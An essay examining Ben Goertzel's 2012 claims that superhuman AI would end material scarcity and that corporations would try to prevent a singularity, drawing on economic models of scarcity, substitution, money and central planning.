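# Will corporations prevent a technological singularity, or be made irrelevant by it?

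## The argument and the words it uses

A technological singularity is a period of technological change, driven by intelligence above the human level, that is too fast and too deep for people to predict what follows. In a short blog post, *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?* (March 11, 2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that advanced technology would reduce material scarcity so much that money, trade and corporations would lose most of their importance (the *irrelevance claim*). He also argued that corporations smart enough to foresee this would probably try to prevent the singularity (the *prevention claim*).

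Goertzel wanted the technology and worried in 2012 that companies would stand in its way. Six months before the post, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) had looked forward to a future in which copies of himself would merge with far more powerful minds. In a later interview with the research firm Info-Tech, the host credited him with the term "artificial general intelligence" and introduced him as the founder of SingularityNET, a decentralized AI network.

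### Singularity, AGI and superintelligence

The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

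The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge built on that passage and gave the singularity its present meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge traced the word to John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity", though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

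Vinge treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and abundance is not part of his definition. Without such intelligence, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. Goertzel added the end of scarcity as a forecast of what superhuman intelligence would do. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the definition, because if a singularity is the point past which prediction fails, nobody is well placed to predict that money will matter little afterwards. Goertzel partly conceded this by presenting the forecast as his own intuition.

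*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, instead define AGI primarily as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that they do, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Under the economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that the systems were replacing labor. Goertzel's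 argument depends on the economic kind of definition, since a machine that passed every exam but produced nothing would leave companies roughly where they were.

*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes one route to it, in which an AGI repeatedly improves itself. Goertzel expected money to fade "as intelligence exceeds the human level", so his forecast concerns superintelligence more than AGI. An economy with AGI could have very cheap labor and still have many firms selling things to one another.

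In 2020, the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2062. By April 2026, O'Neill and colleagues report, the median had moved to 2032. That is well within the life of a thirty-year corporate bond, so a question that could pass for science fiction in 2012 now concerns a period over which companies borrow.

### Scarcity, corporations and shareholder value

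In economics, something is scarce when people want more of it than exists at a price of zero. Tap water in a rich city is plentiful but still scarce in this sense, because people would use more of it if the utility stopped charging. Ending scarcity would therefore be very hard. Goertzel was inconsistent about how much of it he expected to end. He wrote of "abolishing money and scarcity" in one passage and of technology that "radically diminishes" material scarcity in another. The difference matters to shareholders, because a share is a claim on nothing if money disappears but may still be valuable if money only becomes less important.

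A corporation is a legal form for doing business. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, find the same five features in it across the major market economies:

- legal personality, so that the firm itself owns property, signs contracts and goes to court in its own name;
- limited liability, so that the firm's creditors cannot pursue the owners' personal assets;
- transferable shares;
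- management under a board;
- ownership by the people who put in the capital.

A *public* corporation is one whose shares investors can trade freely. Armour and colleagues treat legal personality as a handy label for a bundle of rules about property, authority and lawsuits. Goertzel described corporations as organisms with wills and ways of thinking distinct from those of the people inside them, a much stronger claim that the legal definition does not support.

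*Shareholder value* is the worth of a company to its owners, which investors usually measure by its share price and dividends. Goertzel assumed that every public company aims to maximize it. Taylor (2015), *Reconsidering the rise of ‘shareholder value’ in the United States, 1960-2000*, examined thousands of corporate annual reports and found that American managers began to use the term deliberately and repeatedly only in the early 1980s, and that it became widespread only in the 1990s. Companies pursued profit long before that. But if managers changed how they described their purpose within living memory, they may be able to do so again, and Goertzel's argument depends on their not doing so.

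### The steps

Laid out in order, the argument has five premises.

1. Advanced technology will remove most material scarcity.
2. Without material scarcity, money, trade and corporations will matter little.
3. A public corporation has a clear and rigid goal, which is to maximize shareholder value.
4. A corporation can foresee that a singularity would defeat that goal.
5. A corporation can act to stop the singularity, or at least to hold it off.

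The irrelevance claim follows from premises 1 and 2. The prevention claim follows from all five premises, but it is ambiguous. Goertzel's title asks whether corporations *will* prevent a singularity, while in the post he predicts that they will probably *try*. To try, managers need only think they have a chance, but to succeed they would need real power over a technology that many people in many countries are developing.

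Goertzel was much less confident in his economic forecast than in his prediction about corporate behavior. He introduced the forecast with "I suspect", and his only economic argument for it was the remark that money looks like a product of present scarcity. He wrote that one could "be sure" corporations would fight any attempt by people to abandon them, but that resistance would partly be a response to the economic outcome he forecast.

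Part of Goertzel's case for prevention does not depend on the end of money. He argues that a singularity brings too much uncertainty for a company whose purpose is to raise shareholder value. That is plausible only up to a point. Limited liability caps what a shareholder can lose, which, as Armour and colleagues explain, lets investors spread their money over many companies instead of watching one closely. Diversified investors can tolerate a very risky bet by any single firm. But a singularity would hit every firm at once, and diversification would not protect against that. So the uncertainty could worry investors as a group even while each company's own bet on AI looked attractive to them.

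### Why people would adapt and companies would not

Much of the argument depends on a difference between people and companies. Goertzel thought that most people would go along with a singularity as it approached, because they lack clear systems of goals and readily change even their highest aims when circumstances change. In his 2011 essay, he likewise wrote that people are not built as rational, goal-directed systems, even if some aspire to be. He believed that a public company would adapt less because it has one precisely defined goal, and added that large corporations are well known to be inflexible.

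That last remark is about slowness to change course, which is different from having a fixed goal and works against the prediction. A slow company may be the last to notice that a singularity is coming and the last to organize against it. Goertzel's prevention claim requires a company that keeps its purpose fixed but is quick in everything else.

The claim that humans have flexible goals is also open to doubt. A commenter under the post, signing as Peter A, replied that a corporation is a group of people commanded by its dominant shareholders, who show no sign of flexible goals. Scarcity has already ended for billionaires, the commenter argued, yet many keep accumulating wealth and power. If so, the rigidity lies in the people who control the company, and they would try to own the new technology rather than block it.

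Goertzel saw one way out, which is that people make up corporations, at least until AGI advances much further, and they might leave for other kinds of organization as their values change. Employees can do that by quitting. It is harder for shareholders because of a rule that Armour and colleagues call liquidation protection, which stops an individual owner from withdrawing a share of the firm's assets at will. An owner who loses faith in the company can sell to someone else, but the company keeps its assets. Disillusioned investors would have little effect on the firm unless they acted together or could find no buyers.

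### The two conditions

In the first comment under the post, an anonymous reader objected that companies will have to help bring about the singularity, since any company that holds back will lose to competitors that don't. Intel could hardly refuse to build its next generation of processors. Several other readers repeated this objection.

Goertzel agreed that the point holds as long as new technology looks likely to make companies more money. He replied that he was interested in the moment when large corporations start to think it likely both that further dramatic progress will make money obsolete and that some alternative would preserve a money economy. He expected them to band together at that point to slow progress down. His example of such an alternative was a corporate-controlled "AI Nanny", his name for a mildly superhuman system that would watch over the world and hold off a singularity.

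The reply makes the prediction depend on two conditions. Managers must expect a singularity to do away with money, since otherwise they have ordinary commercial reasons to press on. They must also believe that resisting could prevent this, since otherwise resistance would at best delay it. The second condition resolves a conflict with Goertzel's earlier writing. In 2011 Goertzel listed as a premise that halting the advance of technology is impracticable, and observed that if some powerful states and multinational corporations cut back, many others would not follow. Vinge went further in 1993, arguing that a law against such machines merely ensures that someone else gets them first. On those views, a company could prevent a singularity only through an arrangement that also bound its rivals.

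Goertzel's prediction is one version of a broader idea. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel (2012) reports the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that if no singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the likeliest reason will be a "motivational defeater", meaning that people, or human-level AI, may give up the effort to build vastly superhuman intelligence. Under the prevention claim, corporations are one group with a motive to give up that effort or to make others do so.

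### Either claim could be true without the other

Corporations might become irrelevant without resisting. A commenter called Raven agreed with Goertzel that firms will matter less as scarcity and competition decline, but thought that they could not stop the process and would not conspire to try. Raven saw government regulation as the larger obstacle. The objection about competitors leads to the same conclusion, because each company does what keeps it in business this year, and together they bring about a world in which none of them matters much.

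Corporations might also resist a change that would not harm them. The economist Robin Hanson used "singularity" to mean a sudden jump in the rate of economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimated that a jump on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution would cut the world economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to between a week and a month. Wages might collapse, but owners of real estate, and of businesses that build, maintain or supply the machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. Money would survive, and scarce space would make rents astronomical. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money* (2012), also expected money to last. If either is right, a company that fought the singularity to protect its shareholders would cost them a fortune. It might fight anyway, because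 the prevention claim depends on what managers and investors believe about the future, and they can be wrong.

Companies may also have conflicting interests, though Goertzel wrote of "corporations" as though they had a single one. Another commenter expected old firms with a vested interest to try to break the technology, while new ones packaged and sold their own version. Economists would call this a contest between incumbents, which already earn money in a market, and entrants, which are trying to get in.

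These distinctions affect what can count as evidence. No one can test the irrelevance claim before a singularity, so for now the case for or against it has to come from economic theory. The prevention claim is about what corporations do beforehand, so the conduct of AI companies up to December 2026 bears on it directly. A company racing to build AGI does not by itself refute Goertzel, because he predicted resistance only once firms expect the end of money and see a way to avoid it. Anyone could use that condition to put the prediction off forever, so the fair test is whether managers and investors already take the end of money seriously and, if so, what they do.

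### Where each step comes under test

"What stays scarce when production is cheap" covers the premise that technology removes scarcity. Three sections cover the premise that money, trade and corporations would then matter little: "Whether money and property would survive", "Why firms exist and how AI changes their size", and "Firms that run without people". The last of these includes Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which corporations themselves become superintelligent. "Whether a company has goals of its own" covers the rigid pursuit of shareholder value, and "How investors value a future without money" covers foresight. Two sections cover whether companies have the power to stop a singularity: "Why companies block some inventions and race for others" is about firms acting alone, and "When rival AI companies try to slow down together" is about firms acting jointly. "What the arguments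 support" weighs both claims.

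## What stays scarce when production is cheap

Goertzel expected technologies such as nanotechnology, which would build things at the scale of atoms and molecules, to remove most material scarcity. Part of this is ordinary economics, since a good that becomes cheap to make usually becomes cheap to buy. But it is doubtful that scarcity would hardly matter just because many goods were cheap.

### How a price falls, and where it stops

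Suppose a firm makes a chair for $10 and sells it for $50. A rival that can also make the chair for $10 can profitably take the firm's customers by charging $45, and the firm can then win them back by charging $40. The undercutting ends near $10, the marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more chair. If a new machine cuts the marginal cost to $1, the price falls to near $1 once enough firms own the machine.

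A firm without rivals can keep its price up, and patents and copyrights create this kind of artificial scarcity by law. But even perfect competition can't push the price below marginal cost for long, and automation can lower that cost only so far. A chair takes wood, energy and machine time to make. Automation can remove the wages, even along the whole supply chain if robots also fell the trees and build the robots. But somebody still owns the forest, and if other buyers want the wood, the chair can't sell for long at less than the price of the wood in it.

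No industry has reached that floor yet. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2026 that in a sense nothing has been completely automated, once one counts the labor that went into the machines. In American computers and electronics, capital's share of the value is only about half across the whole supply chain. Removing labor from an entire supply chain would therefore be new, and prices might fall a long way, but they would stop at the cost of whatever inputs people still compete for.

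AI models cost less to supply to each additional user than most products do. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) explains in *AI and the Economy* that a model costs a great deal to develop but very little to copy, so a company can often serve millions of users at minimal extra cost. Each answer still uses electricity and chip time, and a company that charges less than these cost loses money.

Cheaper goods also tend to raise the prices of things that stay scarce. A household that spent $2,000 a month on manufactured goods and can now buy them for $20 has $1,980 left over. It may want a house by the sea, but so may many other households with the same savings, and there are no more of those houses than before. The households bid up the prices, so much of what they saved goes to the owners of coastal property.

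### Hibbard's list

On March 17, 2012, six days after Goertzel's post, Hibbard replied with a list of things likely to keep their economic value after a singularity. The first is *intelligent matter*, meaning matter arranged so that it thinks. Human brains were the only kind Hibbard recognized in 2012, and he called them the most precious thing on Earth. Engineers may one day create huge amounts of intelligent matter, but the supply will always be finite. If people can become more intelligent by adding it to themselves, at least some will want more than any finite supply can provide.

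Influence over public decisions also stays scarce. In Hibbard's view, money helps people gain it, sometimes by buying influence over laws outright and sometimes in subtler, less certain ways. Interesting decisions might remain after a singularity, such as whether and how to regulate the motivations of superhuman AIs and enhanced humans. Technology can't relieve this scarcity, because giving one person more say over a law leaves someone else with less. But whether influence is for sale depends on political rules, and a society could in principle stop selling it.

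Hibbard's third item is land on Earth. Engineers might create more land, as in Larry Niven's novel *Ringworld*, where people live on an artificial ring around a star. Hibbard thought such a project would probably take so much usable energy that it would be difficult even for a post-singularity world, and the ring would still be finite. Much of land's value also comes from its location, and building a ring would not increase the supply of land in places like central Paris.

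Hibbard then mentioned, more briefly, usable energy, certain chemical elements and historical artifacts such as the paintings of Vermeer. Energy and elements are finite, but a civilization that could draw on the whole solar system might have vastly more of both than we have now. The Vermeers are scarce for a different reason. A machine that could place atoms precisely could make a copy that looked just as good, so anyone who paid more for the original would be paying for its history, which a machine can't reproduce.

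Hibbard concluded that money would probably survive as a way to allocate such things. Scarcity means people will need some way to decide who gets a house by the sea, but they could use a lottery or a committee instead of money.

An anonymous commenter on *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?* reached a similar conclusion without relying on any fixed supply. The commenter accepted that fusion power, desalination and the transmutation of elements could reduce scarcity for a while, but argued that expectations would rise too. The commenter would want to send a spaceship to Alpha Centauri, and a neighbor would want to build a floating Disneyland for the children. Population would also grow exponentially once disease and famine were gone. Before long, every city would have a fusion reactor, solar cells would cover the deserts, and people would again need a system to limit the use of resources.

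The population half of this argument looks weak for humans, since birth rates have fallen in almost every country that has grown rich. It is stronger for software, which can copy itself in seconds. The half about rising wants is harder to dismiss, because wanting a private starship would have seemed absurd in 1800, and a few very rich people now pay for rockets.

### A worked example

Hibbard's list shows that some things would stay scarce, but not how much that would matter. If people spent a thousandth of their income on land and Vermeers and got everything else free, Goertzel would be essentially right. A small model shows what determines how much the remaining scarcity would matter.

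Suppose an economy has two goods: manufactured goods, which factories can multiply without limit, and land, which is fixed. At first there is one unit of each per person, and people value them equally and spend half their income on each. Then technology makes manufactured goods 1,000 times more plentiful. How do people now divide their spending?

That depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people replace one good with the other when relative prices change. If the price of goods halves relative to land and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy about 1.4 times as many goods per unit of land. That doesn't make up for the lower price, so they spend a smaller share of their income on goods. With an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as many and the share stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, they buy four times as many and the share rises.

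In the model, the elasticity σ is the same at every level of plenty. R is how many times more plentiful goods have become relative to land. Buyers adjust until the last dollar they spend on goods gives them as much satisfaction as the last dollar they spend on land, so the price of goods relative to land becomes R^(−1/σ). Spending is price times quantity, so multiplying by R gives the ratio of spending on goods to spending on land, R^(1−1/σ). With R at 1,000, the results are as follows.

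| Elasticity of substitution | Price of goods relative to land | Share of spending on goods | Gain in living standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one millionth of the old level | about 0.1% | 2 times |
| 1 | one thousandth | 50% | 32 times |
| 2 | about one thirty-second | about 97% | 266 times |

The last column shows how much *both* goods would have had to increase to please people as much as the actual change, in which only manufactured goods became more plentiful.

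With an elasticity of 0.5, Goertzel is right about manufacturers, whose share of all spending falls from half to a thousandth. But he is wrong about scarcity, because almost all the money now goes to landowners, and people are only twice as well off despite having a thousand times as many goods. Somebody in a small apartment with all the furniture they can use gets very little from another sofa but would pay a great deal for another room. With an elasticity of 2, manufactured goods can replace much of what land provides. For example, taller buildings and faster trains let more people live where they want to. Life improves enormously, and the firms that make the goods receive nearly all the spending.

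In this model, the remaining scarcity hurts people most in the economy where manufacturers matter least. Any elasticity that makes goods nearly worthless also leaves people with something else worth paying for.

Nobody knows which row describes the future. Alex Imas, an economist who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told Patel that economists don't even have data on how consumer demand responds to prices today. Patel gives the example of coal in Britain about 200 years ago. When it became cheaper to use, people bought so much more that total spending on it rose, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. In his other example, cheaper food had the opposite effect, since people can only eat so much.

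Computing seems to have been in both rows at different times. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, but Patel, citing the economist Chad Jones, said the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Trammell offered a deliberately gloomy version of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. Then AI supplied a new use. Patel noted that an H100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though many more and much better chips had come into use. Smarter models make an hour on any chip more valuable. The elasticity can change this much when someone invents a new use, so it is a poor basis for a forecast that runs past a singularity.

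### Whether people ever have enough

The model also assumes that people always want more of both goods. The economist John Maynard Keynes doubted this in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, where he predicted that humanity might solve its economic problem within a century. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they satisfy by rising above others. He expected people to satisfy their absolute needs before long and turn their energies to other purposes, but he conceded that relative needs may have no limit.

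Farming shows how satiation can shrink an industry. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas notes that about 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, although Americans eat more than they did. He cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changing prices. The two-good model leaves out the income effect because it assumes that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions. If people lose interest in manufactured goods as they get richer, manufacturers could shrink even faster than the first row of the table suggests.

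*Social Limits to Growth* (1976), by the economist Fred Hirsch, is about Keynes's relative needs. Hirsch used the term *positional goods* for things whose value depends on how one's share compares with other people's, such as a senior job or a quiet beach. Growth can't supply more of them. If everyone gets a university degree, the degree no longer gives anyone an advantage, and people need a better one. On Hirsch's account, richer societies put more and more of their effort into competing for these goods.

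Imas has some experimental evidence for this. He and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that the experimenters would exclude a random group of others from getting it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and they couldn't infer anything about quality from a random exclusion. They apparently liked having something that others couldn't have. In a later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid on art prints. Being the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist but only 21% to one made by AI. These results suggest that people would still pay for originals even if perfect copies were cheap, though small stakes in a laboratory can't show how people would spend a fortune.

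Competition for rank wouldn't necessarily keep money important. Nobody can buy the title of world chess champion, and a world where most honors couldn't be bought could be fiercely competitive and have little use for money. Positional goods support Hibbard's argument only if they are for sale, as beachfront houses are.

Trammell raised a different objection in a comment on Imas's essay and again on the podcast. Since the Dark Ages, rich people have probably spent a larger share of their budgets than poor people on things like human performers. Average incomes have since grown hundreds of times over, yet the share people spend on human performers is still close to zero. Trammell thinks this is because inventors kept coming up with new things to buy. A medieval Mongolian might have expected very rich people to tire of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend everything on singers, but inventions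 such as aircraft and telephones gave them other things to buy. If superhuman intelligence speeds up invention, people may tire of each product without ever tiring of products in general, and the companies that make them would keep their customers.

Satiation would also have to be nearly universal to end scarcity. Land stops being scarce only when there is more of it than everyone together would take for free, and a few people with unlimited wants can prevent that. Trammell pointed out that someone who tires of material wealth has less reason to save than someone who dreams of exploring the universe or enlarging their mind to the size of a galaxy. Over time the second person saves more and ends up with most of the wealth. This supports Hibbard's point about intelligent matter, which requires only that some people want unlimited amounts of it. Such people seem to exist already. Patel observed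 that Mark Zuckerberg could take his wealth out of Meta as dividends and spend it, but would rather let Meta build more data centers.

### What economists in 2026 expect to stay scarce

Economists who wrote about AGI in 2026 mostly assume that some things will stay scarce. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists what may stay limited, including energy, land, minerals, computing infrastructure, ecological capacity, trusted institutions, human attention, care, legitimacy and positional goods. Zeytoon-Nejad lists only land, energy, physical resources and human time. Both lists overlap heavily with Hibbard's, but neither Ruan nor Zeytoon-Nejad estimates how much people would spend on them.

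Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a more specific argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, using a formal model. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of human checking falls slowly, if at all, because a person has only so many hours and learns only so fast. As the gap between these costs widens, the price of any work that people can measure falls towards the cost of the computation. The high returns go to whoever can confirm that the work is sound, prove where it came from, or accept liability if it fails.

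Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of human checkers to shrink just as demand for them grows. Junior staff learn judgment by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. Senior staff meanwhile train their own replacements by turning what they know into data. The researchers warn that using AI to check other AI would create false confidence rather than solve the shortage, because similar systems tend to have the same blind spots.

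This is convincing for the next few years but less so after a singularity. The scarcity lasts only as long as people insist on a human check or can't trust any other kind. Patel asked whether humans might become the unreliable part of production, and Trammell agreed that they could make machines' output slower or worse. Trammell also expects the rules that now require a human judge, juror or licensed professional to be transitional, because more efficient AI-run systems would tend to outcompete systems that kept those rules. Catalini and colleagues could reply that people will want someone to hold responsible however good the machines get, but that is a claim about what people will value, which can't be settled with their cost curves.

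They are more convincing when they predict that status, provenance and human connection will become more expensive relative to everything else. Imas makes a similar case for what he calls the *relational sector*, the jobs in which a human being is part of what the customer pays for. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers along with artists, and says that these fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But he writes that labor's overall share of income may well fall, and that land, energy and computing power may also absorb a lot of income.

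Catalini and colleagues allow that energy and matter could become abundant, while Ruan and Zeytoon-Nejad count energy among the limits. This disagreement bears on Goertzel's first premise, that material scarcity will end, because only shortages of land, energy and raw materials count against it. Shortages of attention, trust or status instead undermine his next premise, that money and trade would matter little once material scarcity had gone. Even physical limits count for fairly little against the modest version of the first premise, in which technology greatly reduces material scarcity, since a world with a fixed amount of land can still be very rich in everything else.

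### Cheaper thought and dearer phones

The AI industry of 2026 offers a small test of these ideas, because one product has become much cheaper very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard AI tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question.

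The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 66% a quarter, and slows to about 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, before competition and better technology bring the price down. The chair makers were undercut in the same way, but much more slowly. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. One reader of the summary added that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the decline. Another expected the cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than the cost of a test answer, which is what Catalini and colleagues would predict.

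Spending on AI has not fallen along with the price. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run models on benchmarks, finds that the cost of running the most capable models has been rising by a factor of three to eighteen each year, even as any given level of ability gets cheaper. Buyers keep moving up to the newest model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, against $433 million in all of 2023. This looks like the bottom row of the table, in which a cheaper good takes a growing share of spending. It is also what Hibbard would have expected of intelligent matter. But some of the money goes into training future models, which is a bet on demand that doesn't exist yet, so it is too early to estimate an elasticity from these figures.

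Meanwhile AI has made some other goods more expensive. AI chips need large amounts of memory, which made up 63% of the cost of their components by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Phones and laptops need memory chips too, and AI orders and multiyear contracts now tie up roughly half of memory makers' capacity, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), a news report on a forecast by the market research firm IDC. IDC forecast in December 2026 that the average smartphone price would rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. It expects phone shipments to drop below a billion in 2027 for the first time since 2012.

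The rise in the average phone price overstates how much more any given phone costs. Nabila Popal of IDC, quoted in Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026), explained that the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no manufacturer changes a price. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. For people who would have bought one of the missing phones, losing that option may be worse than a price rise.

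Data centers and phone buyers are bidding for the same memory, and data centers can pay more. Memory makers earn higher margins on AI and servers, so IDC expects even the factories that open in 2028 to supply those customers first. As the example of the houses by the sea would suggest, phones have become more expensive while AI has become cheaper. But companies can build more memory factories, and they can't build more seaside. IDC expects the shortage to ease in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Higher phone prices are therefore good evidence of what happens while AI spreads faster than its suppliers can build, but weak evidence about land, status and other things that no factory can produce.

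## Whether money and property would survive

If land, energy and status stay scarce no matter how cheaply machines make everything else, society will still need a way to allocate them. Today it mostly uses money and ownership. Elon Musk has since made a forecast much like Goertzel's. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, he predicted that money would stop being relevant at some point, but acknowledged that electricity and mass would still be limited.

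### What money does

Economists usually list three functions of money. It is a *means of payment*, so a baker can sell bread to a dentist without needing dental work. It is a *unit of account*, a common measure for comparing the cost of a bridge with that of a hospital. It is also a *store of value*, which lets people earn money this year and spend it next year.

All of these functions need scarcity, and most need something else as well. A unit of account is useful whenever people have to choose between things, even if nobody pays. A household can track chores in points, for example. A means of payment also requires separate owners, since a family doesn't pay itself for the flour in its kitchen. The tokens must be scarce too, because nobody would hand over a house for something the buyer could print. A store of value requires all of this to last, because savers are betting that scarce things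 will still be for sale in twenty years and that the owners will still want the same tokens.

So money could lose its functions one at a time, and savings look the most exposed. OpenAI has warned investors that money's role after AGI is hard to foresee. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a December 2024 essay by the blogger L Rudolf L, argues against the common remark that money won't matter by then. In response, a reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that an AI would give people resources merely because they held a government's currency, when AIs would surely have better ways to coordinate exchanges. Someone who owned part of the nuclear plant powering the AIs should do better, provided the ownership held.

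Another reader pointed out that people who say "money won't matter" often mean that saving it now for use after AGI is a bad strategy, and they may well expect money to still circulate then. If humans keep control of AI, material comfort could be so cheap that tiny savings would buy it. One commenter wrote that living in a nice house instead of a cheap apartment makes a large difference to someone's life, but owning a whole planet instead of half of one makes very little. Others replied that they would pay a great deal to live twice as long or to improve their own minds, which returns to Hibbard's point about intelligent matter. Goertzel's irrelevance claim is therefore roughly right for people who want comfort, but badly wrong for people who want to be as clever or live as long as possible.

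### Prices and planners

The main alternative to allocating things by price is planning, and economists have argued for a century about whether it can work. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that an economy without private ownership of factories and machines would have no genuine market prices for them, and so couldn't work out the cheapest way to make anything. Suppose a planner can take a railway through a mountain or around it. The tunnel uses more steel and engineers, and the detour uses more land and fuel. Without prices, the planner has no common measure for comparing the two routes.

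The economist Oskar Lange accepted that planners need prices but denied that they need private owners. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes his proposal that a planning board set prices and revise them by trial and error when shortages or surpluses appeared. Markets find prices in roughly the same way, but under Lange's proposal the state would own the factories.

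Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in pieces scattered among many people. A shipping clerk knows which truck is about to leave half empty, and a warehouse manager knows which surplus stock could fill a gap. Such facts go out of date quickly, and some skills are hard to put into words.

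Hayek used tin to show how prices help solve this problem. If a source of tin fails, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, the people nearest to the event bid up the price. Users on another continent then use less tin, and makers of substitutes produce more, though hardly any of them know what happened. Each needs to know only the price and their own circumstances. On this account, a planner with a perfect computer would still fail because they would lack the data.

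### What AI changes for the planner

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that Hayek's premise is weakening. By learning from records of experts at work, AI can encode skills that people couldn't put into words. It can also analyze far more information than any human head office. Hayek's local shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this at its headquarters from detailed sales data.

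Their formal model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a chain of cafés. The managers put effort into learning their neighborhoods' tastes, and no contract can fully specify that effort. Managers who own their cafés have more reason to put in the effort, because they would keep both the café and the knowledge if they fell out with the chain. So as long as managers can't pass that knowledge on, local ownership works better in the model.

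If AI lets headquarters acquire the knowledge, whether central ownership is more efficient depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which the yield of a manager's extra effort rises when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the fraction of the ordinary yield that the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient when λ > 1 + 3α. If managers could get half the ordinary yield alone, coordination would have to multiply the ordinary yield by more than 2.5 to guarantee that result. If they could get nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough.

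Planning a whole economy is much harder than planning for a café chain, partly because some people would rather mislead the planner. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), by the independent researcher Murat Ova, divides the planner's problem into computing a plan and getting truthful information. Better algorithms have weakened the computational objection to planning, although problems in which half a step brings no gain, such as building half a bridge, remain hard to compute. Getting truthful information is a separate problem because people have reasons to lie. If a planner asks factories how much steel they need, each will overstate its needs, whereas a factory that pays for every ton has a reason to ask only for what it can use.

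This objection holds up better than the one about computing power, but it depends on whom the planner has to ask. Sales records and sensors supply a good deal of information without relying on anyone's honesty. If AIs ran all the factories and a single system could inspect them, there might be nobody in the supply chain with a private reason to lie. The problem would return as soon as the AIs worked for different owners. Greater intelligence alone doesn't settle the old debate, because much depends on how many independent parties are left. L Rudolf L similarly expects money to continue unless one AI system does all the economic planning.

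Consumers would remain independent even then. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, a 2023 column reprinted in Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes Hayek's remark that some knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and infers that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle it. That is plausible for wants that people discover only by choosing. Someone may not know how much living space they would give up for a view of the sea until they see the rent.

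But AI might make prices less informative as well as improve planning. Acemoglu doubted that markets would keep making decentralized use of information when the companies then leading the technology, Google and Microsoft, were in the business of centralizing it. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) adds that if AI systems buy and sell on people's behalf, and their objectives differ from their owners' welfare, market prices will partly reflect the systems' objectives. Ruan expects prices after AGI to still reflect the remaining scarcities, property rights and market power, but not what is good for society.

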